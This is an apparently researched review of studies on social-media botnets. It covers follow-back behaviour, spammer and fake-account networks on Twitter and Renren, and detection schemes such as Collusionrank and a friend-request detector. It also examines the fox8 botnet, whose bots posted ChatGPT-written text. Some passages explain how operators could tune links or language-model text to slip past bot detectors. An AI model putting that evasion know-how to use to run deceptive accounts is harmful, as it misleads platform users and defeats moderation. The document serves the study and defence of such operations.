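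However, real users in these simulations rarely linked to the bots. In the Los Angeles simulation, 300,148 bots received at most about 440 links from real users. By contrast, in the study by Freitas and colleagues, 1,187 users interacted with 120 bots within a month. The defence might do much worse against bots that attract attention at that rate.

A second defence targets botnets that spread spam by retweeting it from bot to bot. Each time an account retweets spam, its penalty score rises by γ^d, where d is the number of retweets between the account and the source, and γ is a number no greater than 1. The platform suspends the account when its score reaches 1. With γ = 0.7, an account two steps from the source gets 0.49 points per retweet, so the platform suspends it after the third. In a simulation with 400 bots and 6,000 ordinary users, this rule caught nearly all the bots in about five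 rounds of spam.

### Bots that began with fellow bots

Links between bots might also help a bot indirectly, if strangers are more willing to follow an account that already has followers. Moghaddam, Khademi and Abbaspour (2019), in *Does Homophily Make Socialbots More Influential?*, came closest to testing this. They ran 128 bots for 40 days and varied whom the bots followed first. A quarter of the bots started by following fellow bots, and the rest started with one of three kinds of outside account.

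All four groups ended with a similar range of follower counts, excluding followers that were the researchers' own bots. The bots that had begun with each other had a slightly higher median follower count but slightly lower Klout scores. The researchers also varied the bots' interests and whether they liked other people's posts, which gave eight combinations. In at least five of these, the bots that had begun with each other had the lowest average Klout score of the four groups, between 1.5 and 3.6 points below the highest.

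These results offer little evidence that links among the bots attract outsiders, but they don't rule it out. While one group was following fellow bots, the other three were following outsiders, some of whom could follow back. The links among the bots may have made up for the first group's missed chances to be followed back. A cleaner test would give some bots extra followers and otherwise treat all the bots the same.

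Twitter did not suspend any of the 128 bots, including the 32 that began by following each other. That group was small, so this is weak evidence of how Twitter would have treated a large botnet.

In a second round with another 128 bots, the researchers tested homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others who are like them. Bots with no built-in similarity to the people they followed averaged 80 followers, while bots that shared both contacts and interests with them averaged 209. But bots showed shared interests by retweeting or liking more posts, so some of the difference may come from greater activity.

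### A cause of follow-backs

In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues isolated the effect of political similarity. They created eight bots that looked like people and whose profile descriptions differed only in which American party they supported and how strongly. They then randomly assigned 842 Twitter users, all of whom had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, to be followed by one of the bots.

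Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot that shared their party. The estimated difference was 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 13.5). Together these figures imply follow-back rates of roughly 14% for bots of the user's own party and 5% for bots of the other. Democrats and Republicans showed the preference about equally, and the strength of the bot's support for its party made no detectable difference overall.

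Random assignment matters because members of a party also tend to share interests, age groups and home regions, any of which could lead them to follow each other. The researchers also balanced the groups on r_in, the share of each user's followers whom the user also followed. The result is therefore unlikely to be explained by one group having more users who habitually follow back.

The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 users over 14 days, but Twitter stopped the bots from following anyone else after two days. The smaller sample makes the size of the effect less certain. Still, the result shows that a real person can follow a bot back simply because they approve of its apparent politics. A mutual link is therefore weak evidence that the person is part of the botnet or knows anything about who runs it.

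Even among users of the same party, only about one in seven followed back, well below the 36% that Elmas and colleagues found among followers of known follow-back accounts.

### How people read follower counts

Other experiments showed participants a profile and varied its follower count. Researchers can control everything else on the page, but participants judge an account they might never have noticed on a real platform.

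Westerman, Spence and Van Der Heide (2012), in *A social network as information*, showed each participant one of six mock Twitter pages. Accounts with too few or too many followers seemed less expert and less trustworthy than those in between. A narrow gap between the number of followers and the number of accounts followed made the owner seem more competent. Neither number affected how much goodwill participants thought the owner had.

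Valsesia and colleagues found a much simpler effect. They showed 276 students an Instagram profile and asked how influential its owner was, from 1 to 9. The average answers were:

| | Follows 49 accounts | Follows 21,530 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 58 followers | 2.07 | 2.16 |
| 15,457 followers | 6.09 | 4.80 |

The larger follower count raised perceived influence in both columns. Following thousands of accounts reduced the gain. An account that moved from the top left of the table to the bottom right, as one might through mass follow-backs, would gain about two-thirds as much as it would have without following anyone else.

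The two studies seem to disagree about accounts that follow many others. Trading follows narrows the gap between an account's follower and following counts, and a narrower gap made the owner seem more competent in the first study but less influential in the second. The difference between competence and influence may partly explain the conflict. But Valsesia and colleagues also asked 200 Twitter users about expertise, which is closer to competence. They rated accounts with 15,457 followers 5.77 when the accounts followed 49 others and 5.70 when they followed 21,530, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit of a narrow gap may therefore depend on the numbers shown.

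The effect of a large following also depends on who is posting and what they post. Medical Xpress' *Retweeted health messages may not be what the patient ordered* (2012) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted health messages more when they came from doctors with many followers, but only if the doctors had written the messages themselves. When such doctors retweeted someone else's message, their credibility fell. When people without medical training retweeted health messages, having many followers made the messages more credible. Jin and Phua, in *Following Celebrities' Tweets About Brands*, found that a celebrity's follower count affected credibility, and that its effect on people's involvement with a product depended on whether the tweet was positive or negative about it.

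Follower counts affect judgement, sometimes strongly, but not consistently. Valsesia and colleagues found a large effect when they multiplied the count by more than 250. The change is far smaller when a bot gains 39 followers from other bots, as in the 120-bot study, and its effect could be negligible.

Judging an account to be influential is also different from deciding to follow it. Mosleh and colleagues' design could measure that decision directly if the bots differed in follower count instead of party. In their experiment, every bot started with about 1,000 followers to make it credible, so the results can't show whether those followers made any difference.

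## Records of suspended accounts on Twitter and Renren

Researchers chose whom the bots in those experiments followed, so the results can't show how real operators build a following. Suspended accounts are better evidence. On Twitter, thousands of suspended accounts were densely linked to each other, while on Renren most fake accounts had no links to other fakes.

### How spammers gained followers on Twitter

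Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network*, started from an August 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 54,981,152 accounts and nearly 2 billion follow links. In February 2011 they revisited every profile and found that Twitter had suspended 379,340 of the accounts. Because Twitter could also suspend accounts for inactivity, they kept only the 41,352 that had posted at least one blacklisted web address through a link-shortening service. They called these accounts spammers but did not test whether software ran them.

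The spammers were fewer than 0.08% of all accounts, yet they followed more than 15 million users, over 27% of the network. About 1.38 million users followed at least one spammer. Spammers also followed 82% of these users, and that 82% supplied 91% of all follow links to spammers. The researchers concluded that spammers gained most of their followers by following people and waiting for them to follow back. They call this exchange of links between unrelated users "link farming". A snapshot doesn't show which of two links came first, so some of these users may have followed a spammer before the spammer followed them. Most of the users whom spammers followed didn't follow back, and fewer than 8% were following any spammer.

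The median spammer had 35 followers, compared with 7 for the median user in a random sample of 300,000. The averages were 234 and 36. Nine-tenths of the spammers had fewer than 234 followers, so a small number of accounts with far more must have raised the average.

Ghosh and colleagues also ranked every account by PageRank. The last column of this table shows how many spammers would appear at each level if they were spread evenly through the ranking:

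| PageRank position | Spammers found | Spammers expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 7 | about 8 |
| Top 100,000 | 304 | about 75 |
| Top 1 million | 2,131 | about 752 |

Spammers were four times as common in the top 100,000 as in the whole network, but no more common than average in the top 10,000. About 95% of spammers ranked below the top million. This fits the earlier calculation that a follow-back adds little PageRank when it comes from an account that follows thousands of others.

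### Social capitalists

Ghosh and colleagues found that just 100,000 users supplied 60% of the links to spammers, an average of about 51 each. These users returned, on average, 80% of the follows they received from spammers, and 71% of them had more than 1,000 followers, compared with fewer than 0.3% of the random sample. The researchers had expected the follow-backs to come from other fake accounts and from ordinary users with few followers, who might return a follow out of politeness, but users with few followers rarely followed spammers back.

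The researchers called these 100,000 users social capitalists because they seemed to collect followers to promote their own legitimate content. Many described themselves with words such as "marketing" and "entrepreneur", and some promised in their profiles to follow back. The group also included accounts for Barack Obama, Britney Spears and the airline JetBlue.

Most social capitalists were probably real, but a sizeable minority may have been fake. By July 2011, Twitter had suspended 18,826 of their accounts, and another 4,768 no longer existed. Three volunteers examined 100 of the remaining accounts and all agreed that 86 were real. If all the suspended and missing accounts were fake, about two-thirds of the original group would be real. Fake accounts were more common among users who followed spammers who did not follow them. Of the 10,000 such users with the most links to spammers, Twitter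 had suspended 9,725.

In a small live test, the researchers created an account with no profile details, posted two tweets and followed 500 of the social capitalists. Within three days, 65 of them (13%) followed back. That is far below 80%, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers had chosen users who followed many spammers, which favoured people with high return rates in 2009, and some may have changed their habits since. The bare profile may also have put people off.

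The 65 followers placed the new account in the top 9% of Twitter users by PageRank. That rank took few followers to reach, because nine-tenths of the random sample had 36 or fewer.

In *Analyzing Spammer's Social Networks for Fun and Profit*, Yang, Harkreader and colleagues (2012) identified 2,060 spam accounts. Among users with close follow links to these accounts, they found 3,818 "social butterflies", who followed large numbers of accounts. When new accounts with empty profiles followed 500 social butterflies, 47.8% followed back within 48 hours, compared with 1.8% of 500 normal accounts. A spammer could therefore gain about 26 times as many followers by following social butterflies as by following the same number of normal accounts.

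Following back was common among popular users at the time. *Identifying the Community Roles of Social Capitalists in the Twitter Network* (2014) classes 70% of the users with more than 10,000 followers in its Twitter data as social capitalists. It identifies them by the overlap between their follower and followed lists, which doesn't show why they followed back. Even so, an investigator in those years could not treat a popular account as unusual just because most of its links were mutual.

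### Collusionrank

Ghosh and colleagues proposed Collusionrank, a score meant to discourage people from following spammers. It works like PageRank in reverse, lowering an account's score when it follows spammers rather than raising it when others follow the account.

The calculation starts from a list of known spammers. If there are k of them, each gets a starting score of −1/k, and everyone else starts at zero. In every round, each account's score is divided equally among its followers. An account u then gets a new score,

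c(u) = 0.85 × Σ c(v)/in(v) + 0.15 × d(u),

where the sum runs over the accounts v that u follows, in(v) is the number of followers v has, and d(u) is u's starting score. The rounds continue until the scores settle. The platform then scales PageRank to run from 0 to 1 and Collusionrank from −1 to 0, and adds the two.

If a known spammer has a score of −1 and 50 followers, each follower receives 0.85 × (−1/50) = −0.017. Somebody who follows 88 such spammers receives about −1.5 in total, which is worse than any one spammer's score. An attacker can't lower somebody's score by following them, because the penalty passes from a spammer to its followers and not to the accounts it follows.

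The penalty can also reach spammers the platform hasn't identified, because a spammer who follows a social capitalist picks up part of the penalty that the social capitalist received for following known spammers. When bots in a botnet follow each other, identifying one bot penalises every bot that follows it. An isolated botnet would escape the penalty as long as the platform had identified none of its members, but mutual following alone gives such bots only average PageRank.

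The researchers tested the method with 600 known spammers, chosen at random from the 41,352. More than 40% of the spammers ranked in the top fifth of users by PageRank. In the combined ranking, 94% fell to the bottom tenth. Of the 304 spammers in the PageRank top 100,000, 284 dropped below position 40 million.

The social capitalists fell even further, with 98% ending up in the bottom tenth. Among the 100,000 users with the highest PageRank, about 20,000 dropped to very low positions, including 17,493 social capitalists. The social capitalists who dropped followed a median of 88 spammers, while the 1,376 who kept their high positions followed a median of 27.

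Ghosh and colleagues count the demotion of social capitalists as a success, since the aim was to make them more careful about whom they follow. But most of them were probably real people, and many were popular for other reasons too. The test also couldn't show whether a penalty would change anyone's behaviour. And because the 600 known spammers came from the same sample as the rest, it is less clear how the method would treat spammers who avoided social capitalists.

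### Links among suspended Twitter accounts

Ghosh, Korlam and Ganguly (2011), in *Spammers' Networks within Online Social Networks*, examined the links that suspended accounts had with each other. They used a July 2009 snapshot with 41.7 million accounts and selected 4,491 that Twitter later suspended and that had more than 1,000 followers and followed more than 1,000 accounts. These had over 730,000 follow links among themselves, about 163 per account. The group's density was

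730,000/(4,491 × 4,490) ≈ 0.036,

more than 40,000 times that of the whole network.

This comparison exaggerates how much the spammers sought each other out, because most Twitter users had few links, while the researchers had deliberately selected accounts with thousands. A fairer baseline is an account that follows others in proportion to their popularity. Each of the 4,491 had over 1,000 followers, so together they received at least 0.3% of the network's 1.47 billion follow links, and the baseline account would send them at least that share of its follows. The suspended accounts sent the group an average of 4.74%, at most about 16 times as much. That is a clear excess, but more than 95% of their follows went to accounts outside the group.

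Real people who trade follows can also be densely linked, so an investigator could not distinguish them from a botnet by density alone. The 100,000 social capitalists had 180,741,277 links among themselves, or about 1,800 each, which gives a density of 0.018. That is half the density of the suspended group, but there were more than 20 times as many social capitalists.

The 4,491 suspended accounts also had many contacts in common, including 345 accounts that each followed more than 1,000 of them. Ghosh, Korlam and Ganguly interpreted this as large-scale collaboration. But spammers working separately would also find the same people if they all looked for users who follow back.

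A small experiment by the same researchers suggests how spammers might then find each other. They created an account and used it to follow 45 users who had many links to known spammers. Within a day, the account gained 33 followers, including suspicious accounts that it had not followed. Spammers seem to watch who follows these users and then follow the newcomers, some of whom will be other spammers. Spammers can become linked this way without coordinating.

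Yang, Harkreader and colleagues found some evidence of planning. Their 2,060 spam accounts had 9,868 links among themselves, a density of only 0.0023, and 521 of the accounts had no such links. When the researchers grouped the accounts by the malicious web addresses they posted, 87.8% of the links fell within a group, as one would expect if operators linked their own accounts together. This evidence would be weaker if one group contained most of the accounts, since most links would then fall inside it anyway. In the live test, only 0.6% of 500 spam accounts followed back, so automatic follow-backs are an unlikely explanation for the mutual links, unless many of the accounts had stopped operating by then.

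In *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, Thomas, Grier and Paxson studied 25,860 fake accounts that flooded Twitter discussions of Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011. The median account had 122 followers, 85% of them in the same attack, and followed 121 accounts, 76% of them in the attack. If the median account is typical, the group's conductance was about 0.2.

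The attackers probably bought the accounts in bulk and added the links themselves. Thomas, Grier and Paxson found nearly a million accounts with similar registration details, and 80% of them had no followers and followed nobody, so the seller doesn't seem to have supplied the links. Some links dated back to May, seven months before the attack. The researchers were unsure what the links were for, but suggested that the attackers may have hoped to avoid suspension or rank higher in Twitter's search results.

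### Fake accounts on Renren

For *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) worked with Renren and could see data that outsiders can't, including friend requests and when each link formed. They examined 667,723 fake accounts that Renren had banned by February 2011.

Over 70% of these accounts had no link to any other fake. The paper also gives the figure as 80%, and other numbers in it imply a share of about 86%. The fakes that did have such links formed 7,094 separate groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members. These were the five largest:

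| Accounts | Inside links | Outside links | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,541 | 134,941 | 9,848,881 | 0.97 |
| 631 | 1,153 | 104,074 | 0.98 |
| 68 | 67 | 7,761 | 0.98 |
| 51 | 50 | 15,349 | 0.99 |
| 37 | 40 | 14,431 | 0.99 |

For the largest group, the conductance is

9,848,881/(2 × 134,941 + 9,848,881) ≈ 0.97.

The average account in that group had about four fake friends and 155 real ones. The groups of 68 and 51 had just enough inside links to hold together, so removing any one link would split the group. Every group on Renren had more outside links than inside links, so none fitted the pattern that Sybil defences are designed to detect.

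The researchers then asked whether anyone had built the largest group on purpose. Fake friends are most useful to a new account, because they make it look established before it approaches real people, so an operator who wanted this effect would link the fakes to each other first. The researchers put the links of 1,000 randomly chosen members in order of time and found that links to other members were scattered almost at random among links to accounts outside the group. Only a few accounts had an unbroken run of links to other members.

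An operator could produce the same scattered order on purpose by mixing requests to fakes with requests to real users, but most accounts in the group seem to have linked to other fakes by accident. Over a third had only one fake friend, and 94% had ten or fewer, which would do little to make an account look popular.

Yang, Wilson and colleagues also proposed how fakes could link to each other by accident. They examined three programs for managing fake Renren accounts, all designed to send friend requests to popular users. A fake that makes enough friends becomes popular itself, so the programs will sometimes send it a request. Fakes accepted nearly every request they received, so a link would usually follow. The researchers couldn't confirm that the banned accounts had used these programs. Their 2011 conference paper describes the programs' method as snowball sampling, moving outward from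 known users to their contacts. The 2014 version adds that the programs used Renren's own friend recommendations. Click records are consistent with this explanation. In a sample of 50,000 fakes, 61% of clicks were friend requests sent from Renren's list of popular users or from its recommendations, compared with about 8% for normal users.

The fakes could work together without being linked to each other. Of the 237,205 fakes that shared any content before Renren banned them, more than half had shared exactly the same set of items as at least one other fake. Some of these matches are weak evidence of coordination, because a quarter of the fakes had shared only one item. But fakes that shared nearly identical content also tended to do so on the same day. The follow graph would have shown almost none of this coordination.

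### A detector based on friend requests

Instead of looking for clusters of fakes, Yang, Wilson and colleagues built a detector from the behaviour of individual accounts. They compared 1,000 fakes with 1,000 normal accounts, all of which volunteers had checked by hand, and found three especially useful differences:

- **Request rate.** Fakes sent friend requests much faster. A limit of 40 an hour would have caught about 70% of them without flagging any of the normal accounts.
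- **Acceptance rate.** People accepted 26% of the fakes' requests on average, compared with 79% for normal users, who mostly approached people they already knew.
- **Clustering coefficient.** This averaged 0.0006 for the fakes, which mostly befriended strangers, and 0.0386 for normal users.

A simple rule flagged accounts that sent more than 20 requests in a set interval and had an acceptance rate below 50% and a clustering coefficient below 0.01. It caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal accounts. A more complex machine-learning method did about equally well.

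Even with an error rate of 0.5%, about half of the accounts the rule flagged would belong to real people if one account in 200 were fake. Renren used different thresholds, which it kept confidential and adjusted in response to customer complaints. From August 2010 to February 2011, it used the detector to ban nearly 100,000 accounts. During two weeks in December, it received about 1.5 complaints for every 100 bans, and nearly half of those complaints came from fake accounts. The researchers treat the complaint rate as an upper limit on mistakes, but it would miss real users who lost an account and didn't complain.

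Links among the fakes would raise both their clustering and their acceptance rates, so an operator who knew how the detector worked would have a reason to add them. Yang, Wilson and colleagues simulated this response on Renren's Peking University network, which had 170,000 accounts. If real users accept 26% of a fake's requests, the fake has to send about a third of its requests to other fakes to reach an overall rate of 50%. After 1,000 fakes had sent 100 requests each, an ordinary community detection algorithm picked out a group that contained all of them, and over 99% of the accounts in it were fake. After 2,000 requests each, the group still contained every fake, but more than a third of its accounts were real.

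The researchers suggested measuring how often outsiders accept requests from a group as a whole. Friendships among the fake accounts don't affect this rate. In the simulations, this measure clearly separated the fake groups from real communities. Renren allowed only 50 requests a day, so a platform that checked daily would have several days to find a group before the group blended in with real users.

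### Why the two networks look different

The groups differed widely in how many links their members had to one another. The third column shows how many accounts in the same group an average member followed on Twitter or was friends with on Renren.

| Group | Accounts | Inside links per account | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended Twitter accounts with over 1,000 followers | 4,491 | 163 | 0.036 |
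| Twitter social capitalists, mostly real | 100,000 | 1,807 | 0.018 |
| Russian election accounts on Twitter | 25,860 | about 92 | about 0.004 |
| Twitter spam accounts | 2,060 | 4.8 | 0.0023 |
| Largest group of fakes on Renren | 63,541 | 4.2 | 0.00007 |

Part of the difference comes from Renren's rule that both users must agree to a link, whereas on Twitter only one of two fake accounts had to act to create one. The rule had a limited effect because Renren's fake accounts accepted almost every request from each other.

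How researchers chose the accounts probably matters more. Ghosh, Korlam and Ganguly considered only accounts with more than 1,000 followers, which had survived long enough to build large networks. The Renren data included many short-lived accounts, and 64% of the fakes had shared nothing before Renren banned them. About 15% of the fakes also came from the new detector, which looked for accounts whose friends didn't know each other and so would tend to miss tightly linked fakes. This bias can't explain the whole result, though, because Renren had caught the other 560,000 accounts by different means, such as internet addresses, spam keywords and user complaints.

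Spammers on the two networks also targeted different users. Fake accounts on Renren sought out popular users, often using photographs of attractive young people, and 77% of the fake accounts in the hand-checked sample posed as women. Twitter's spammers relied heavily on users who followed back. Nearly a fifth of the 100,000 most responsive users were accounts that Twitter later suspended, so a spammer searching among them would often find other spammers.

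About 95% of the follows by the 4,491 Twitter accounts went to accounts outside their group. Similarly, 97% of the links from accounts in Renren's largest group went outside it. Among these accounts, only the Russian election bots clearly got most of their followers from each other.

### Accounts missing from the records

Suspension records omit fake accounts that a platform failed to catch, and there can be many of these. Thomas, Grier and Paxson found 975,283 accounts registered in the same way as the Russian election bots, of which Twitter had suspended only 20%. The total is approximate, because about 4% of the 150 accounts checked manually were not fake. Most of the accounts were dormant, so they may have given Twitter little reason to act.

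The suspended accounts that researchers choose to study can be unusual as well. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) examined 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. Twitter caught 77% of them within a day of their first tweet, so most never had time to build a following, and fewer than 9% formed ties with regular users. The 41,352 spammers in the link-farming study had lasted long enough to appear in the 2009 snapshot. They had also posted blacklisted addresses, although blacklists contained only 8% of the addresses that suspended accounts posted.

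These gaps could bias the evidence on mutual following in either direction. If dense links among fake accounts drew a platform's attention, densely linked groups would be over-represented among suspended accounts. If the links made accounts look established enough to avoid suspension, as the Russian attackers may have hoped, the most successful groups would be missing from the records.

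## A case study: the fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter bots that the platform had failed to catch. They were exposed because their operator mistakenly let them post ChatGPT's refusals. The researchers also measured who followed whom within the group, providing rare data on a botnet that used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

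### A phrase and three websites

When ChatGPT refused a request in early 2023, it often used the words "as an AI language model". A bot operator who posted its output without checking would post the refusals too. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from 1 October 2022 to 23 April 2023, an idea they credit to two Twitter users, and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

The phrase alone was a poor way to identify bots. The researchers examined 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who had posted or retweeted something ChatGPT wrote. The other 24 were probably bots, but their text read so naturally that it was hard to be sure.

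Some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of them. Yang and Menczer named this group "fox8" after the first site, which is unrelated to the real news outlet at fox8.com.

One operator almost certainly ran all three sites. Two of the domains were registered on 8 February 2023 and the third a day later, and all three pointed to the same IP address. The sites took their articles from outlets such as Vox and Forbes, named no editors and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

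The shared links don't prove that the same operator ran the accounts, since anyone can link to a website. But the accounts had other things in common, and only about 3% of their tweets contained the links. Many posted selfies taken from elsewhere on the internet, and most of their profiles mentioned cryptocurrencies or blockchains. They also divided their activity in similar ways, with an average of 26% original tweets, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. Human accounts in a comparison group varied much more.

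The bots' recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed that a language model had written them, some of which mentioned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. About 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. Another 12% came from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter. These shares are a poor guide to what the bots usually posted, because harmful requests are much more likely than others to produce a refusal. Yang and Menczer caution that ChatGPT may not have written everything the bots posted.

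All 1,140 accounts were found because they had posted the telltale phrase, so the data leave out any bots in the botnet that never posted it. In the follow graph, links to any such bots count as links to outsiders.

Yang and Menczer (2024) later published the study in a journal under the same title. The abstract is identical, including the figure of 1,140 accounts.

### Dense but not isolated

Yang and Menczer report that the average bot had 74.0 followers and followed 140.4 accounts. Within the group, it had 13.7 followers and followed 13.4 accounts. The remaining columns of this table follow by subtraction and division:

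| Average per bot | In all | Inside the group | Outside the group | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 74.0 | 13.7 | 60.3 | 81% |
| Accounts followed | 140.4 | 13.4 | 127.0 | 90% |
| Both together | 214.4 | 27.1 | 187.3 | 87% |

Each bot could have had up to 1,139 followers inside the group, so the density was

13.7/1,139 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

The fox8 bots followed each other far more often than chance would predict. Even on the Twitter of 2009, with about 42 million accounts, somebody who followed 140 accounts at random would have followed about 0.004 members of a given group of 1,140 on average. The bots followed an average of 13.4. But real people with a shared interest also follow each other far more often than chance would predict. The social capitalists, most of them real people, had a density of 1.8%, higher than fox8's.

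The fox8 group was well connected to accounts outside it, with a conductance of about 0.87. This is much closer to the 0.97 of the largest group of fake accounts on Renren than to the roughly 0.2 of the Russian election bots on Twitter. Fewer than a fifth of the average fox8 bot's followers came from inside the group.

Undetected bots could change these figures. If the researchers found only half of the botnet, and the bots followed each other at random, each bot would have had about 27 followers from inside the full botnet, or 37% of its total. The conductance would fall to about 0.75, so most of the botnet's links would still be to outsiders.

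Links within the botnet raised the average follower count from about 60 to 74, a useful boost for a small account but hardly enough to make it look popular. The effect on PageRank would have been smaller still. If every bot matched the averages, only 9.5% of the score it passed on would have gone to other bots in the group. Ignoring outside followers, each bot's score p would satisfy p = 0.15/N + 0.85 × 0.095p, where N is the number of accounts in the network. This gives about 0.16/N, slightly more than the 0.15/N of a bot without followers.

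### Signs of engineering

Yang and Menczer argue that an operator engineered these links, because the bots' follower and following counts within the botnet had almost identical distributions, both concentrated around the average. The standard deviation was 5.2 for followers and 5.8 for accounts followed.

Each link inside a group adds one to the group's total in-degree and one to its total out-degree, so the two averages must be equal in any group, human or automated. The similar averages for fox8 are therefore not evidence of mutual following. The small gap between 13.7 and 13.4 probably comes from incomplete follower lists or from accounts that the researchers left out of one of the averages.

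The narrow spread is better evidence. If each bot had followed every other bot with the same probability of 1.2%, the standard deviation would have been

√(1,139 × 0.012 × 0.988) ≈ 3.7.

The real figures are somewhat higher, but they still resemble the output of a simple program more than ordinary follower counts, where most accounts have few followers and a few have very many.

However, this compares follower counts across all of Twitter, where a celebrity can have millions of followers, with follower counts inside a group of 1,140 accounts, where nobody can have more than 1,139. A fairer comparison would be with the links inside a group of about 1,000 real cryptocurrency enthusiasts, but Yang and Menczer do not report those figures.

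A comparison within the botnet avoids part of this problem. The bots followed an average of 140.4 accounts, with a standard deviation of 236.6, but the number of fellow bots they followed varied much less. If they had come across each other by following many cryptocurrency accounts, the bots that followed the most accounts should also have followed the most fellow bots, and that number should have varied more. A separate rule for following other bots would explain the difference, although a few bots that followed extremely large numbers of accounts could account for much of the variation in the totals.

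None of these figures shows how many of the links were mutual. If the bots were arranged in a circle and each followed the next 13, every bot would have 13 followers and follow 13 others, but no two would follow each other. Yang and Menczer write of "mutual account following", but the preprint doesn't give the share of links that were mutual. If the bots had chosen each other at random, only about 1.2% of follows within the botnet would have been returned.

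It is also unclear how many of the bots' outside followers were following them back. The average bot followed 127 outsiders and had 60 outside followers, so outsiders returned at most 47% of the bots' follows. At the 36% rate that Elmas and colleagues found, about 46 of the 60 would be follow-backs. But the number could be close to zero. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, and some of their followers may have predated the botnet. Others may have been undetected bots or bought followers.

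The public data don't seem to show which fox8 bots followed each other. The Observatory on Social Media's *Fox8-23 AI-powered social bot dataset* (2023) contains recent tweets from the 1,140 bots and 1,140 human accounts, but its description doesn't mention follower lists. Twitter ended free data access for researchers in 2023, so Yang and Menczer warned that repeating the analysis might become impossible.

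### Replies and retweets among the bots

The bots also replied to each other and retweeted each other, which makes an account look active as well as connected. To judge whether this was unusual, Yang and Menczer compared the botnet with the other 7,972 accounts that had posted the phrase. The probability that one bot had replied to another given bot was 0.2%, about 12 times the 0.016% for pairs of accounts in the comparison group. Retweets showed a similar pattern.

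The gap looks much smaller when measured per account. On average, a bot replied to two or three other bots, while an account in the comparison group replied to about 1.3 others in that group. The comparison group was seven times as large, so its members had many more accounts to reply to.

It is also unclear whom the comparison group represents. Its members had all posted or retweeted the same phrase about AI at least once, which is weak evidence that they formed a community. Real people who discuss cryptocurrency every day might well reply to each other as often as the bots did. If the hand-checked sample of 100 was typical, about an eighth of the comparison accounts were also bots, and any replies among them would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

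The researchers chose this group because randomly sampled Twitter users would probably have had no contact with each other. The choice is reasonable, and the result shows that the bots interacted more than loosely connected users with a common topic. It is weaker evidence that an operator arranged the replies. The content of some replies is stronger evidence, since the bots occasionally held conversations in which ChatGPT seems to have written both sides.

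The bots also engaged with accounts outside the group. Fox8 bots filled the replies, retweets and likes of @GlobalEconNews, the official account of one of the three websites. A visitor looking at this activity would have seen mostly the operator's own accounts.

### What the detectors missed

Yang and Menczer tested whether existing tools could have found the bots without the telltale phrase. One of these tools, Botometer, scores a Twitter account from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of its profile, posts and connections. With a cut-off of 2.5, it caught almost none of the 1,140 bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the fox8 bots looked human by most of the measures it used.

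The researchers then tried tools for detecting machine-written text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave scores close to zero even to tweets in which the model identified itself as an AI. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, did better. It scored each tweet from 0 to 100, and Yang and Menczer averaged the scores for each account. The bots averaged 57.7 (standard deviation 2.6), and the human accounts averaged 48.6 (standard deviation 9.7).

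With a cut-off of 52.7, this method reached an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, with recall, the share of bots that the method flags. A perfect detector would score 1.

The F1 of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds. If the scores followed bell curves, the cut-off that gives this F1 would flag about 97% of the bots and 34% of the humans. Half of the test accounts were bots. If only one account in 100 were a bot, about 97% of the accounts flagged at those rates would be human. The researchers also chose the cut-off that gave the best result on these same accounts.

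Yang and Menczer confirmed the problem in a field test on a random sample of accounts that had tweeted in the second week of May 2023. The method flagged 815 (41%) of the 1,986 accounts that had at least one suitable tweet in English. The researchers examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, enough to flag an account that had posted nothing else.

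The researchers suggest that coordination would have been a better clue, because the bots linked to the same sites, used similar hashtags and interacted with each other. But they used the follow graph only to describe a group they had already found by other means, and didn't build a detector from the coordination signals or try to find the bots from follow links alone. An investigator starting from the graph would have had to distinguish a group with a density of 1.2%, and most of its links leading elsewhere, from many similar-looking communities of real people.

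Other researchers have since used fox8-23 to test bot detectors. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) warns that a detector that performs well on fox8-23 may not perform as well on current bots, because the fox8 bots revealed themselves and were relatively easy to spot.

### AI-run networks exposed since 2023

Investigators have since exposed several larger or more political networks but have published little about who followed whom. In July 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that it had searched 968 X accounts (*Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*). The accounts belonged to a bot farm that the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed and Russia's security service, the FSB, operated. The operators used AI to invent profiles, often of Americans, according to the announcement, which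 gives no evidence about follow links. SecurityWeek reported that the software behind the accounts, Meliorator, could make one fake persona repeat another's posts. An investigator could detect that kind of coordination from the posts, without any follow data.

A month later, the security firm CyberCX described at least 5,000 X accounts, most of them dormant, that a language model was almost certainly controlling. Its summary, *Green Cicada Network* (CyberCX, 2024), bases its conclusions about the system partly on malformed output, much as Yang and Menczer had started from misplaced refusals. The summary contains no evidence about who followed whom.

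In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) reported that the network had returned, with accounts that claimed to be from Australia, the United States or the Philippines. In their abstract, they cite coordinated messages and the structure of the text as evidence of a language model, and don't mention follow links. The newsletter aspicts reported in *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* that the network had 130 accounts, including 27 hijacked Australian ones. Follow data for the hijacked accounts would be hard to interpret, because some of their followers had presumably followed the original owners.

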